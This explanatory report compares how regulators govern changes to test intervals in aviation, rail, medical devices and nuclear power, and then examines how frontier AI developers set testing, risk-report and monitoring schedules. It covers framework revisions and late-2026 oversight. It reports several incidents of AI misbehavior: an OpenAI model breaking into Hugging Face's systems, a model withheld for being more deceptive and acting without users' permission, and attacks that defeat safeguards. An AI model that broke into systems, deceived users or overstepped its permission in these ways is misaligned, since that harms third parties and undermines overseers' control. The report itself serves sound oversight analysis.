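The NRC can judge a longer test interval by its effect on a reactor's core damage frequency. Regulators of aircraft, railways and medical devices usually have no single measure of risk for the whole system. Instead, they ask what a particular failure could do, whether anyone would notice it, and how far the change departs from what they last approved.

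### How airliners get their first intervals

Manufacturers and airlines set most maintenance tasks for a new airliner with a method called MSG-3, named after the industry's Maintenance Steering Group. Specialists take each important system, list the ways it can fail and sort each failure by its effect:

| Effect of the failure | Crew would notice it | Hidden from the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Threatens safety | Category 5 | Category 8 |
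| Disrupts flights | Category 6 | Category 9 |
| Only costs money | Category 7 | Category 9 |

A seized backup pump would be in category 8 if the aircraft could be lost when the main pump also failed. The specialists then look for a task that would prevent or reveal the failure and propose an interval in flight hours, takeoffs and landings, or calendar time. According to the article *Maintenance Steering Group-3 (MSG-3)*, one principle behind the method is that extra maintenance cannot make equipment more reliable than its design allows.

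A steering committee of airlines and manufacturers reviews the proposals, and FAA staff approve the resulting list, according to the FAA's *Maintenance Review Boards, Maintenance Type Boards, and Original Equipment Manufacturer/Type Certificate Holder* (2024). Ten aviation authorities, including those of the US, the EU and China, follow the IMRBPB's *International MRB/MTB Process Standard (IMPS)* (2022). An update was on the agenda in May 2026, according to *IMRBPB Annual Meeting 2026*, a notice from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA.

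### How an airline lengthens an interval

An airline starts with the intervals in the approved list and can change them in two ways. It can ask the FAA to accept each new interval, or it can get the FAA to accept a *reliability program*, a written method the airline then uses to change intervals itself. Under the FAA's *Reliability Program Methods* (2018, last edited July 2026), an airline with such a program can adjust most intervals without prior approval, though the FAA can still review the changes afterwards. This resembles the surveillance frequency control program for reactors, except that the airline does not have to calculate an accident frequency.

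The evidence comes from the airline's own records, such as pilots' reports, unplanned part removals and what mechanics find during scheduled checks. The airline sets numerical standards for acceptable performance, and a board of experienced staff approves changes. The airline may choose standards that suit its operations and finances, but it may never treat a failure that directly affects safety as acceptable. Letting the airline choose is sensible for failures that only delay flights, because the airline pays for the delays.

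Inspections that find no faults can make a longer interval look better supported than it is. Suppose an airline must check a valve every 6,000 flight hours but usually does so at 4,500, when the aircraft is already in the hangar. The airline's records then show how the valve performs over 4,500 hours, little more than half of a proposed 8,000-hour interval. The FAA's measure for this, *task yield*, is the actual interval as a percentage of the permitted one, which is 75 percent in this example.

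After a change, many airlines check whether failure counts exceed an alert level. If a fleet averages four failures of a part per quarter, and failures are independent, an alert level set two standard deviations above the average triggers an alert at nine or more failures. With no change in the failure rate, this happens in about 2 percent of quarters. If the rate doubles, the chance of an alert is 41 percent in any one quarter and 88 percent within a year. The FAA warns that an alert level is only a prompt to investigate, not the lowest acceptable level of safety.

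Alerts work poorly for hidden safety faults because these may appear only once in several years across a whole fleet. The FAA therefore does not let airlines change some intervals.

### Why certification maintenance requirements are harder to change

A *certification maintenance requirement* (CMR) is a scheduled check that the aircraft's safety case depends on. Most CMRs are meant to find a hidden fault that could combine with another failure to cause a disaster. Manufacturers identify CMRs during design certification, and the FAA makes them a condition of the design's approval.

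The interval usually comes from a calculation. Under the FAA's *Certification Maintenance Requirements* (2011), a manufacturer must show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, which means a probability of about 10⁻⁹ or less, measured per flight hour. Suppose that a backup part develops hidden faults at a rate *a*, the main part fails at a rate *b*, and mechanics check the backup every *T* hours. As with a standby pump, the backup is broken for an average fraction *aT*/2 of the time, so:

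frequency of losing both ≈ *abT*/2

If both rates are 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, the longest interval that meets the limit is 2,000 hours.

An airline with 20 aircraft might perform this check 300 times in ten years, over 600,000 flight hours, and never find a fault. As with the reactor pumps, that record is too short to confirm the assumed failure rate, because at that rate the airline would expect only 0.6 faults. The FAA therefore warns that repeated clean checks may not justify a longer interval.

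Instead, it generally expects experience across the world fleet to show that the original failure rates were too pessimistic, and a new calculation to show that the longer interval still meets the safety requirement. Over 30 million flight hours, the assumed rate predicts 30 hidden faults in the backup part. If mechanics had found and reported only 15, the best estimate of *a* would be half as large, and the formula would allow an interval of 4,000 hours.

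The FAA office that approved the design must also approve the change, after the manufacturer, airlines and maintenance specialists have reviewed it. A draft update to the FAA's 2011 *Certification Maintenance Requirements* classifies any change to a certification maintenance requirement (CMR) as a design change, but the FAA still listed the 2011 version as active in 2026. In Europe, EASA likewise requires approval for variations to an aircraft's airworthiness limitations.

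An airline can sometimes delay a CMR check on one aircraft because of an event outside its control. The CMR document must state the longest permitted delay, and the local regulator must agree first. Since the intervals are based on averages, one late check adds little risk. The FAA forbids using such delays to extend the interval across a fleet.

A manufacturer can avoid some CMRs by relying on an ordinary category 5 or 8 task that serves the same purpose. Because the airline could otherwise lengthen that task's interval too far through its reliability program, the manufacturer marks the task, and the airline may not exceed the interval the CMR would have had. The FAA's *N 8900.541* (2020), a notice to its inspectors, applies the same limit to short-term extensions. Some manufacturers set the ordinary task's interval at half the CMR interval for extra margin.

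The draft would go further by requiring a manufacturer to state that lengthening the ordinary task's interval to the aircraft's full design life would not increase the safety risk. Few checks that matter to the calculation could meet that condition, so more of them would probably become CMRs.

In the 2011 guidance, the FAA wants some inspections when a hidden fault would leave the aircraft one failure away from disaster, even when, by calculation, the fault could remain for the aircraft's whole life. The agency also prefers a reliable automatic warning to a CMR, though the designer must consider whether the warning system could itself fail unnoticed.

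The process has a gap for routine servicing. The FAA says the process is not meant to set normal tasks such as lubrication, although poor lubrication wore out the jackscrew on Alaska Airlines Flight 261. A CMR can cover a check for dangerous wear. The draft also lets engineers use their judgment to propose a lubrication task as a CMR when a numerical analysis might not show the need for it.

### Six criteria for European railways

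Under the EU railway rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), the company making a change, called the proposer, first decides whether the change affects safety. If it does, the proposer uses expert judgment and six criteria to decide whether the change is significant. The rules cover changes to operations and maintenance as well as equipment.

Suppose a train operator uses ultrasound to inspect its axles for cracks every 200,000 km and wants to extend the interval to 300,000 km. Two years ago it extended the interval from 150,000 to 200,000 km and judged that change not significant.

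| Criterion | What the proposer considers | The axle inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Failure consequence | The credible worst case, allowing for safeguards outside the system | A broken axle could derail a full train, and little else would prevent it: *points to significant* |
| Novelty | What is new to the industry or to this company | Same method, but the company has never run axles this far between inspections: *mixed* |
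| Complexity | How complicated the change is | One number in the maintenance plan: *points to not significant* |
| Monitoring | Whether the company can follow the effects and step in | Nobody can see a crack grow between inspections: *points to significant* |
| Reversibility | Whether the company can go back | It can restore the old interval, but must quickly inspect axles already past it: *mostly points to not significant* |
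| Accumulation | Recent changes that the company judged not significant | The two steps together double the interval: *points to significant* |

The last criterion matters more than the doubling suggests. Suppose a crack takes 500,000 km to grow from detectable to dangerous, and each inspection independently misses one detectable crack in ten. If a crack becomes detectable just after an inspection, the operator has three more chances to find it at the original interval, two at the present one and only one at the proposed one. The chance of missing it every time rises from 0.1 percent to 1 percent and then to 10 percent. Each change raises that chance tenfold, so together they make a missed crack a hundred times as likely.

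The operator should therefore treat the change as significant. But the regulation contains no scores or weights, so another operator could give more importance to the change being simple and easy to reverse. The proposer must keep a record of its reasons, so an inspector can at least challenge them.

The European Commission explains in the regulation's introduction that the decision has three possible outcomes. If the change is not significant, the company follows its own safety procedures. If it is significant, the company must carry out the common risk management process. In some cases other EU rules also require a safety authority to act, for example by authorizing a modified vehicle.

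In the common process, the company identifies the hazards and shows that it controls each one. It can apply an accepted code of practice, compare the system with a similar one already known to be safe, or estimate the risk explicitly. For the axles, a recognized maintenance standard that supports 300,000 km for the same steel, load and speed might be enough. Without such a standard, the operator would need data on crack growth and on how many cracks its inspectors miss.

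An independent assessment body then reviews the process and its results, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013, Article 6* (2013). The proposer appoints this body unless national law already names one. The main weakness is that the review begins only after the proposer has called its own change significant, so a proposer that wants to avoid the cost of an assessment has a reason to call the change not significant.

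US rules for passenger trains rely more on experience in service. Guidance in the federal regulations, reproduced by CustomsMobile, recommends that operators start with cautious intervals and adjust them as they collect operating data. Airlines take a similar approach.

### Medical devices: what a change could do

Many medical devices reach the US market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold. The manufacturer must make a new submission before a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". This test is broader than the NRC's questions about increased risk, because a change meant to improve the device can also require a submission.

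The manufacturer makes the first decision here too. If it concludes the change could not have a significant effect, it records its reasons and goes ahead, though the FDA may later disagree. Suppose the maker of a hospital infusion pump wants its manual to recommend a battery test once a year instead of every six months. If the pump checks its own battery at every start and sounds an alarm when charge is low, the change might not be significant. But if the annual test is the only way to discover a failing battery, the pump could stop delivering a vital drug while a patient is being moved between wards, and the case for a new submission is much stronger.

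FDA guidance from 2017 tells manufacturers to compare a changed device with the most recently cleared version, so that small changes don't add up unnoticed. A manufacturer that lengthened the battery test interval from six months to nine, and later to twelve, would have to justify the whole increase from six to twelve.

### Approving changes in advance

Repeated submissions suit AI software poorly because manufacturers may want to retrain it often. The FDA therefore lets them submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the original application. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, they can make the listed changes without a new application for each one. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), covers devices submitted through the 510(k) route, devices that need full premarket approval, and new types of lower-risk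 device (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, such a plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their impact. In a hypothetical example, software finds 92 percent of collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software on images from a new scanner if the retrained version still finds at least 90 percent of the collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images.

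The test needs enough images to show whether the software meets the pass mark. With 500 X-rays of collapsed lungs, the margin of error on a result of 92 percent is about 2.4 percentage points either way, so the test could not reliably distinguish 92 percent from 90. If each update were compared only with the previous version and could perform one point worse, ten updates could take the software from 92 percent to 82 without breaking the rule. A fixed floor of 90 percent prevents this. The FDA also asks manufacturers to assess the collective effect of all the planned changes.

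Whether a plan can include monitoring frequency depends on who is monitoring what:

- **The device monitors a patient.** Suppose software searches hospital records for signs of sepsis every 15 minutes, and the manufacturer wants it to search every 30. This changes how the device works, so it could go in a plan if the manufacturer specified the new frequency and showed how it would test for late warnings.
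- **The manufacturer monitors the device.** How often it checks the software's accuracy in use can form part of the plan's method for testing and following up changes. The guidance is about modifying the device, however, and does not appear to treat less frequent checking as a change that a plan can authorize by itself.

A manufacturer could probably still propose a schedule with conditions, such as monthly accuracy checks for the first six months after an update, then quarterly checks if every result stays above 90 percent. The FDA would then approve in advance both the longer interval and the evidence needed to use it. If the manufacturer promised monthly checks without such a condition, switching to quarterly checks later would depart from its authorized plan, and it would generally need to go back to the FDA.

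Change control plans are narrower than the reactor program, in which one approved method covers most test intervals. A device manufacturer must name its changes beforehand so that the FDA knows what it is authorizing, but a useful change that nobody foresaw may need a new submission. In August 2024 the FDA published draft guidance that extends the idea beyond AI to other medical devices, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*.

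### Evidence, decisions and accumulated changes

| Regime | Main evidence | Who decides | Check on small changes adding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline reliability program | The airline's failure and inspection records | The airline, by a method the FAA has accepted | Alerts when failures rise; fixed ceilings for some tasks |
| Certification maintenance requirement | Worldwide failure data and a new calculation | The FAA | One probability limit for all the intervals that affect a failure condition |
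| EU railway change | Expert judgment; a full risk assessment if significant | The company; an independent body reviews significant changes | Recent changes judged not significant count toward the decision |
| Ordinary FDA device change | The manufacturer's risk assessment and tests | The manufacturer first; the FDA if it needs a submission | Comparison with the last cleared version |
| FDA change control plan | Tests and pass marks set in advance | The FDA approves the plan; the manufacturer applies it | Assessment of all planned changes together |

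The FDA's comparison with the last cleared version is the easiest of these checks to apply, because a reviewer needs only two versions of the device. The railway criterion covers more, because it can include changes to different parts of a system, such as a heavier axle load and a longer inspection interval. But it depends on the company keeping a good list of past changes and consulting it honestly.

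The FAA's probability limit is the strictest check, but it applies to one failure condition at a time. A hundred conditions, each just within the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, would together produce a catastrophic failure about once in ten million flight hours. An engineer who reviews one interval sees only that interval's contribution to the risk, whereas a reactor's risk model would add the contributions together.

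## Who sets testing and monitoring intervals for AI models

The FDA approves a device maker's plan for updating AI software before the maker uses the plan. Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models choose their own test intervals and can change them without asking a regulator. They set these intervals in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on when a company tests its models for severe risks and what it does with the results. These risks include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and models that evade human control. Twelve developers published a framework after a 2024 summit in Seoul.

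An AI model can become more dangerous between tests, even though it doesn't wear out as an idle pump does. Its developer may train it further, or users may learn to get more out of it, for example by connecting it to better tools. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Developers set separate schedules for testing what a model can do, reporting on its risks, and monitoring it in use. A company can report on risks twice a year using older test results, and it can monitor every conversation without learning what the model could do for a more skilled attacker.

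### What prompts a test

OpenAI's testing rules tie tests to events and set no calendar interval. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company tests every frontier model before releasing it to the public. It also tests AI agents that substantially advance the state of the art, even if only its own staff will use them, and existing models that it is about to deploy in a significantly different way. It runs automated tests first, and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, can then ask for slower and more expensive work, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts. OpenAI says it now releases models too often to rely on the slower methods each time.

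The framework also covers small updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable, but the company may need a test to notice that. OpenAI partly addresses this in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote in May 2026 to meet legal requirements. OpenAI says there that it may "from time to time" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have changed. That wording doesn't commit OpenAI to running any. OpenAI is also rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models are approaching or crossing thresholds that date largely from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

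Other developers once published specific testing intervals. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently the software uses it. In the February 2025 version, the company replaced both figures with a general promise of regular testing. It also planned to set alert levels low enough to warn of a dangerous capability before the next round of tests. This is a sensible way to allow for the gap between tests, but outsiders can't check whether the alert levels are low enough without knowing how long the gap is.

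The South Korean company Naver had aimed to test its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. In July 2026 it replaced that schedule with assessments before and after launch, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise their frameworks.

Tying tests to events is reasonable, because an unchanged model may not need a quarterly test, while one that improves quickly may need several a quarter. But a test triggered by a model's release comes late if staff have already used the model internally for months. A trigger defined by a phrase such as "significantly more capable" also leaves the developer to decide when it applies.

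### From three months to six at Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest example of how an interval can change. Under the first version, from September 2023, the company assessed its models after a fourfold increase in effective compute or three months of further development, whichever came first. In October 2024 it extended the three-month limit to six months.

Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that it finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. The extra days let staff get better performance out of the model, so the company lengthened the interval to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company adds that the shorter interval had led teams to favor frequent tests over more thorough tests and better methods.

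The concern about quality was real, because when Anthropic reviewed its first year, it found that some tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Without these techniques, a model can look less capable than it is. Still, a three-day overrun justifies a short grace period better than it justifies three more months. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, but its explanation includes no estimate of how much more capable a model could become during the added time.

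No regulator had to approve the change, and the changelog does not list who in the company approved it. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose revisions. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, replacing the six-month limit and the fourfold compute trigger with a promise of regular risk reports. The table shows the main steps.

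| Version | What prompts a full assessment or analysis | Scheduled public report |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or three months | None on a fixed schedule |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Fourfold growth, or six months of accumulated improvements | None on a fixed schedule |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No fixed compute trigger or six-month test limit | Risk report every three to six months |
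| 3.4, July 2026 | Public release of a significantly more capable model, or a finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | Risk report every three to six months, covering the company's models up to a date at most 30 days before publication |

The compute trigger would have mattered most if progress sped up. In a footnote, Anthropic gives the example of effective compute growing ninefold in a year. At that rate, it grows about 1.7-fold in three months and threefold in six. Fourfold growth takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit would apply first.

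If progress then doubled in speed, so that two years' progress took one, effective compute would grow fourfold in less than four months, and the compute trigger would require an assessment before the six-month limit did. With the six-month limit alone, effective compute could grow ninefold between assessments. The old compute trigger would have shortened the interval automatically, whereas the current policy relies on Anthropic to recognize when a model is significantly more capable.

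In its defense, Anthropic says it can no longer specify in advance which tests will settle the question. Earlier in February 2026, it had acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached one threshold, the one for automating AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgment than it would like. Repeating a test on schedule does little good if the result no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. That is a reason to replace the tests, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic also dropped the compute trigger. According to Zhu, Anthropic's announcement gave the new reporting schedule but did not mention that the trigger had been dropped.

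### Reports on a schedule

Anthropic's risk reports describe its models' capabilities, their safeguards and the company's view of the overall risk. The interval between reports is the longest gap in routine public information. If a report is published about a month after its cutoff date and the next one follows six months later, the public may not learn of a safeguard change made the day after the first cutoff for about seven months.

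Anthropic must publish a risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already publicly analyzed. For a model used only inside the company, it must publish one within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated AI research. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, so the deadline doesn't limit how long staff can use the model beforehand.

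Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. The board and the trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks. The company has to get an outside review only if the trust requests one, or if a report both covers models that can automate AI research and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures. That check should catch a late report, but it doesn't cover whether the report's conclusions were right.

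OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary in any of these cases:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice.

These exceptions reduce repetitive paperwork. However, the first is only as reliable as the evidence that capabilities have stayed the same, and OpenAI does not promise to run a full set of tests every six months to gather that evidence. The company also says it will update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example after a serious incident.

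### Monitoring models in use

Monitoring is meant to catch harmful behavior as it happens, so the most important interval is the delay between an act and its detection. The share of activity that goes unmonitored also matters. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment in which a model can use tools. It expanded this monitoring after a July incident in which one of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

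OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work on long tasks. The model failed in important ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed, and running those tests twice as often would probably not have revealed the failures. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions, then restored limited access.

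In 2024 Anthropic described plans for several layers of monitoring. Fast classifiers would check requests and answers in real time, and slower ones would analyze the answers in more depth afterwards. It now plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for threats as models approach the ability to automate AI research.

Neither company's framework sets a maximum delay for detecting harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists monitoring that catches malicious users "within an acceptable time frame" as one possible safeguard against misuse, but does not define that time frame. An attacker who needs an hour could finish before a daily review. A fixed limit would let an outside auditor check for such a gap.

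### What the law requires

The EU, California and New York regulate these developers mainly by requiring them to publish a framework, follow it and report to the authorities. The table lists the duties that relate most directly to intervals.

| Rules | Dates | Must anyone approve a longer test interval? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Assess the framework at least every 12 months; send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days; consider updating reports on the most capable models every six months | No; the developer informs the AI Office |
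| California's SB 53 | Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies; publish a materially changed framework, with reasons, within 30 days | No; the developer tells the state its schedule and publishes its reasons |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Report safety incidents within 72 hours, once the law takes effect in January 2027 | No; the developer sets test intervals in its own framework |

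The EU's reporting deadlines are firmer than California's, because a company that signs the code can't extend them itself. But signing is voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The code also doesn't set a single interval for full capability tests.

In California, a developer could send summaries of its risk assessments every six months instead of every three by notifying the state's Office of Emergency Services in writing. The developer doesn't have to wait for an answer, though the state could still argue that the new schedule was unreasonable. The summaries matter because they cover models that staff use before the public sees them. However, the deadline applies to sending the summaries, so it doesn't guarantee new tests every three months.

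California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. This gives published intervals some legal force but also gives companies a reason to avoid precise ones, since a missed three-month deadline is easier to prove than a failure to test "regularly". Companies can also keep stricter promises in a separate voluntary document. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and handles its legal duties in a different compliance framework.

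A legal minimum can also lead a company to weaken a stricter voluntary promise. Microsoft used to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every 12 months, and gave the reason in its changelog as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". The EU code requires an assessment at least once a year but allows more frequent ones.

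### How firm the promises are

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all 12 developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A developer that adopted the group's best practice on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so developers could do much better using existing practices.

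The criteria on continuous monitoring and on comparing its results with preset thresholds belonged to a category called risk treatment, where the median score was 21 percent. The scores cover written promises rather than what companies do, and they predate the 2026 revisions. Stelling and colleagues also found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing important actions. They concluded that the frameworks may work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

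To examine what happens when companies revise these promises, Zhu compared 12 pairs of successive versions from seven developers and followed 710 commitments through them. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, what triggered it or how strongly it bound the company. Zhu then checked whether a reader could have learned of each change from the developer's own account of the revision.

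The AI company xAI published no account of its four revisions. The other eight contained 392 material changes:

| What the developer's account told readers | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only the general topic, or the commitment without how it changed | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing | 118 | 30% |

Developers left 18 percent of their changes to test triggers and risk thresholds unmentioned, the lowest share of the nine categories. But they fully identified only 40 percent, so a reader would often learn that something about testing had changed without learning what. For example, when Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, it said only that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

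Seventy-five percent of the existing commitments that changed materially became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments and counts a minor edit the same as a major one, so it doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall.

Developers failed to fully identify 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened one. They did not mention 33 percent of the weakening changes at all, compared with 30 percent of the strengthening ones. This suggests that companies describe weaker promises more vaguely, but not that they are much more likely to omit them.

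The exact percentages depend on judgment. Claude models did much of the coding, including for the policies of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Zhu resolved the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. When Zhu rechecked the disputed cases, the share of changes with no mention fell from 53 percent to 30 percent, while the share not fully identified fell only from 67 percent to 64 percent. The share not fully identified is therefore the more reliable measure.

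Zhu recommends requiring developers to list each material change and whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five revisions, but not for the 2026 rewrite that dropped its compute trigger. A list would take little work, since the company already knows what it changed. Developers still would not have to justify a longer interval with evidence, but outsiders would at least know when to ask for it.

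### Oversight in late 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can therefore challenge a poor test schedule after a company adopts it, but the company doesn't need permission beforehand.

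California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

OpenAI has tightened its internal reviews. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. The company has also begun writing safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning continues. It called full safety cases an aspiration and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

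These reviews can stop a release. According to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to act without the user's permission. But OpenAI decides whether its own evidence is good enough. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

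Outside evaluators are starting to get more access to AI models. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to study its models and safeguards from inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary by thezvi, reports that Apollo will have a team of six there for four months. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings merely because they are unfavorable. The commentary welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of a September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI plans more such work after this first phase, but a four-month project does not establish how often outsiders will check its models.

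OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement signed in September 2026 in which the company agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. OpenAI's first assessors are starting work before that body exists.

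## Could the nuclear procedure govern AI intervals?

Suppose an AI developer runs its full set of tests for dangerous capabilities every three months and wants to run them every six. If a regulator asked it to justify the change as a reactor operator would, the developer would have to describe the system before and after the change, list the accidents that the tests help prevent, and estimate how much more likely the longer interval would make them. It would then compare the increase with a limit and submit the case to someone who can reject it. Developers can already do parts of this, but nearly every step relies on something that nuclear regulators have and the AI field lacks.

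### A fixed baseline and a list of accidents

A reactor operator compares two versions of the same plant that differ only in their test schedule. Staff test the same pump in June that they tested in March, but an AI model may change a great deal in those three months. If it does, the developer would be changing the interval and the system at once.

A developer could set a fixed baseline by naming one version of the model, with its tools and safeguards, and promising new tests whenever any of these changes by more than a stated amount. That version could then run for at most six months without being tested. The comparison would be straightforward, but it would cover only the easier case, because a model that its developer leaves unchanged becomes more dangerous only through what users and attackers learn to do with it.

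Baselines can also drift from one request to the next. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that developers increasingly judge a model by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds compared with human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's product. If each model only has to be about as safe as the last, total risk can climb without any single comparison revealing it. EPRI's method for containment leak tests avoids this problem by measuring every extension against the original schedule. A developer could likewise measure each change against the first interval it published.

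The NRC first asks an operator about accidents that the plant has already evaluated. Frontier AI safety frameworks mostly name categories of harm, such as large cyberattacks, which are too broad to show which test guards against which accident. Records of past incidents don't solve this problem. Ziosi and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents rely largely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that drew the most attention rather than the most likely or the worst ones.

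Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a way to build such a list. Assessors start from a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it can reach through its tools, and trace how each could lead to harm. They also work backward from possible harms to their causes. With such a list, a regulator could at least ask whether a longer interval affects any of the accidents on it. The list would never be complete, because an AI system can fail in ways nobody anticipated.

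### Failure rates

Engineers estimate a pump's failure rate by counting faults in many similar pumps. They can assess a power grid by dividing it into generators, lines and breakers, looking up how often each fails and combining the figures. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that this approach doesn't work for AI because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and retraining can change how the whole system makes decisions. They compare assessing an AI system to modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

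They still argue that useful estimates are possible. In their method, assessors break a scenario into steps and place its likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. They record the evidence and assumptions behind each judgment, and a workbook combines the results into a report card. Ziosi and colleagues describe related work in which researchers estimate how often an attack would succeed without AI, then use test scores to estimate how much AI changes each step. Researchers have built nine models of cyberattack risk this way.

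Bands an order of magnitude wide are useful for a first look at which risks matter, but they are too coarse to compare two test intervals. Suppose a longer interval doubles a risk. If the original estimate is equally likely to lie anywhere in its band on a logarithmic scale, doubling it moves it into the next band only about 30 percent of the time, and the report card would look the same the other 70 percent.

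The developer could instead do a bounding analysis using the top of the band. If assessors put the yearly chance of a severe accident from an undetected fault between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000, doubling the time that faults go undetected would add at most one in 10,000 a year. This result is only as reliable as the assessors' reasons for the upper figure, which would be mostly expert judgment for an accident that has never happened.

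### Risk limits

Even with a good estimate of the risk, there would be nothing to compare it with. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. According to Ziosi and colleagues, AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, levels of ability at which a company must add safeguards or stop. These thresholds don't set how much extra risk a longer test interval may add, and they leave out circumstances such as how many people want to misuse the model.

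Capability thresholds can still limit an interval if the developer leaves a margin below them. Suppose a company must add safeguards once a model scores 60 percent on a test of hacking skill, and scores have risen by up to 3 points a month. To be sure of acting in time, the company has to act at 51 percent if it tests every three months, and at 42 percent if it tests every six. The same reasoning applies to raising a pump's pass mark when the next test is further away, and it doesn't require an estimate of accident frequency. The EU's code of practice already calls for a safety margin that allows for improvement after a test, but Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often omit such margins.

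AI regulators could probably adopt this kind of margin sooner than any other part of the nuclear procedure. It assumes that scores will keep rising at their past pace, but a new training method could add 20 points in a month. The developer would therefore still need a rule requiring an immediate test after such a change.

### Independent safeguards

A plant can accept a slightly less reliable pump because other equipment would still cool the core. An AI developer could similarly argue that trained refusals, automatic filters and monitoring would contain a fault until the next test. That argument depends on how well these safeguards work and whether they fail independently.

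Ziosi and colleagues say that many AI safeguards are recent and some have no sustained record in real use. Attackers can often restore abilities that developers have tried to remove from a model. In one public competition, participants produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies.

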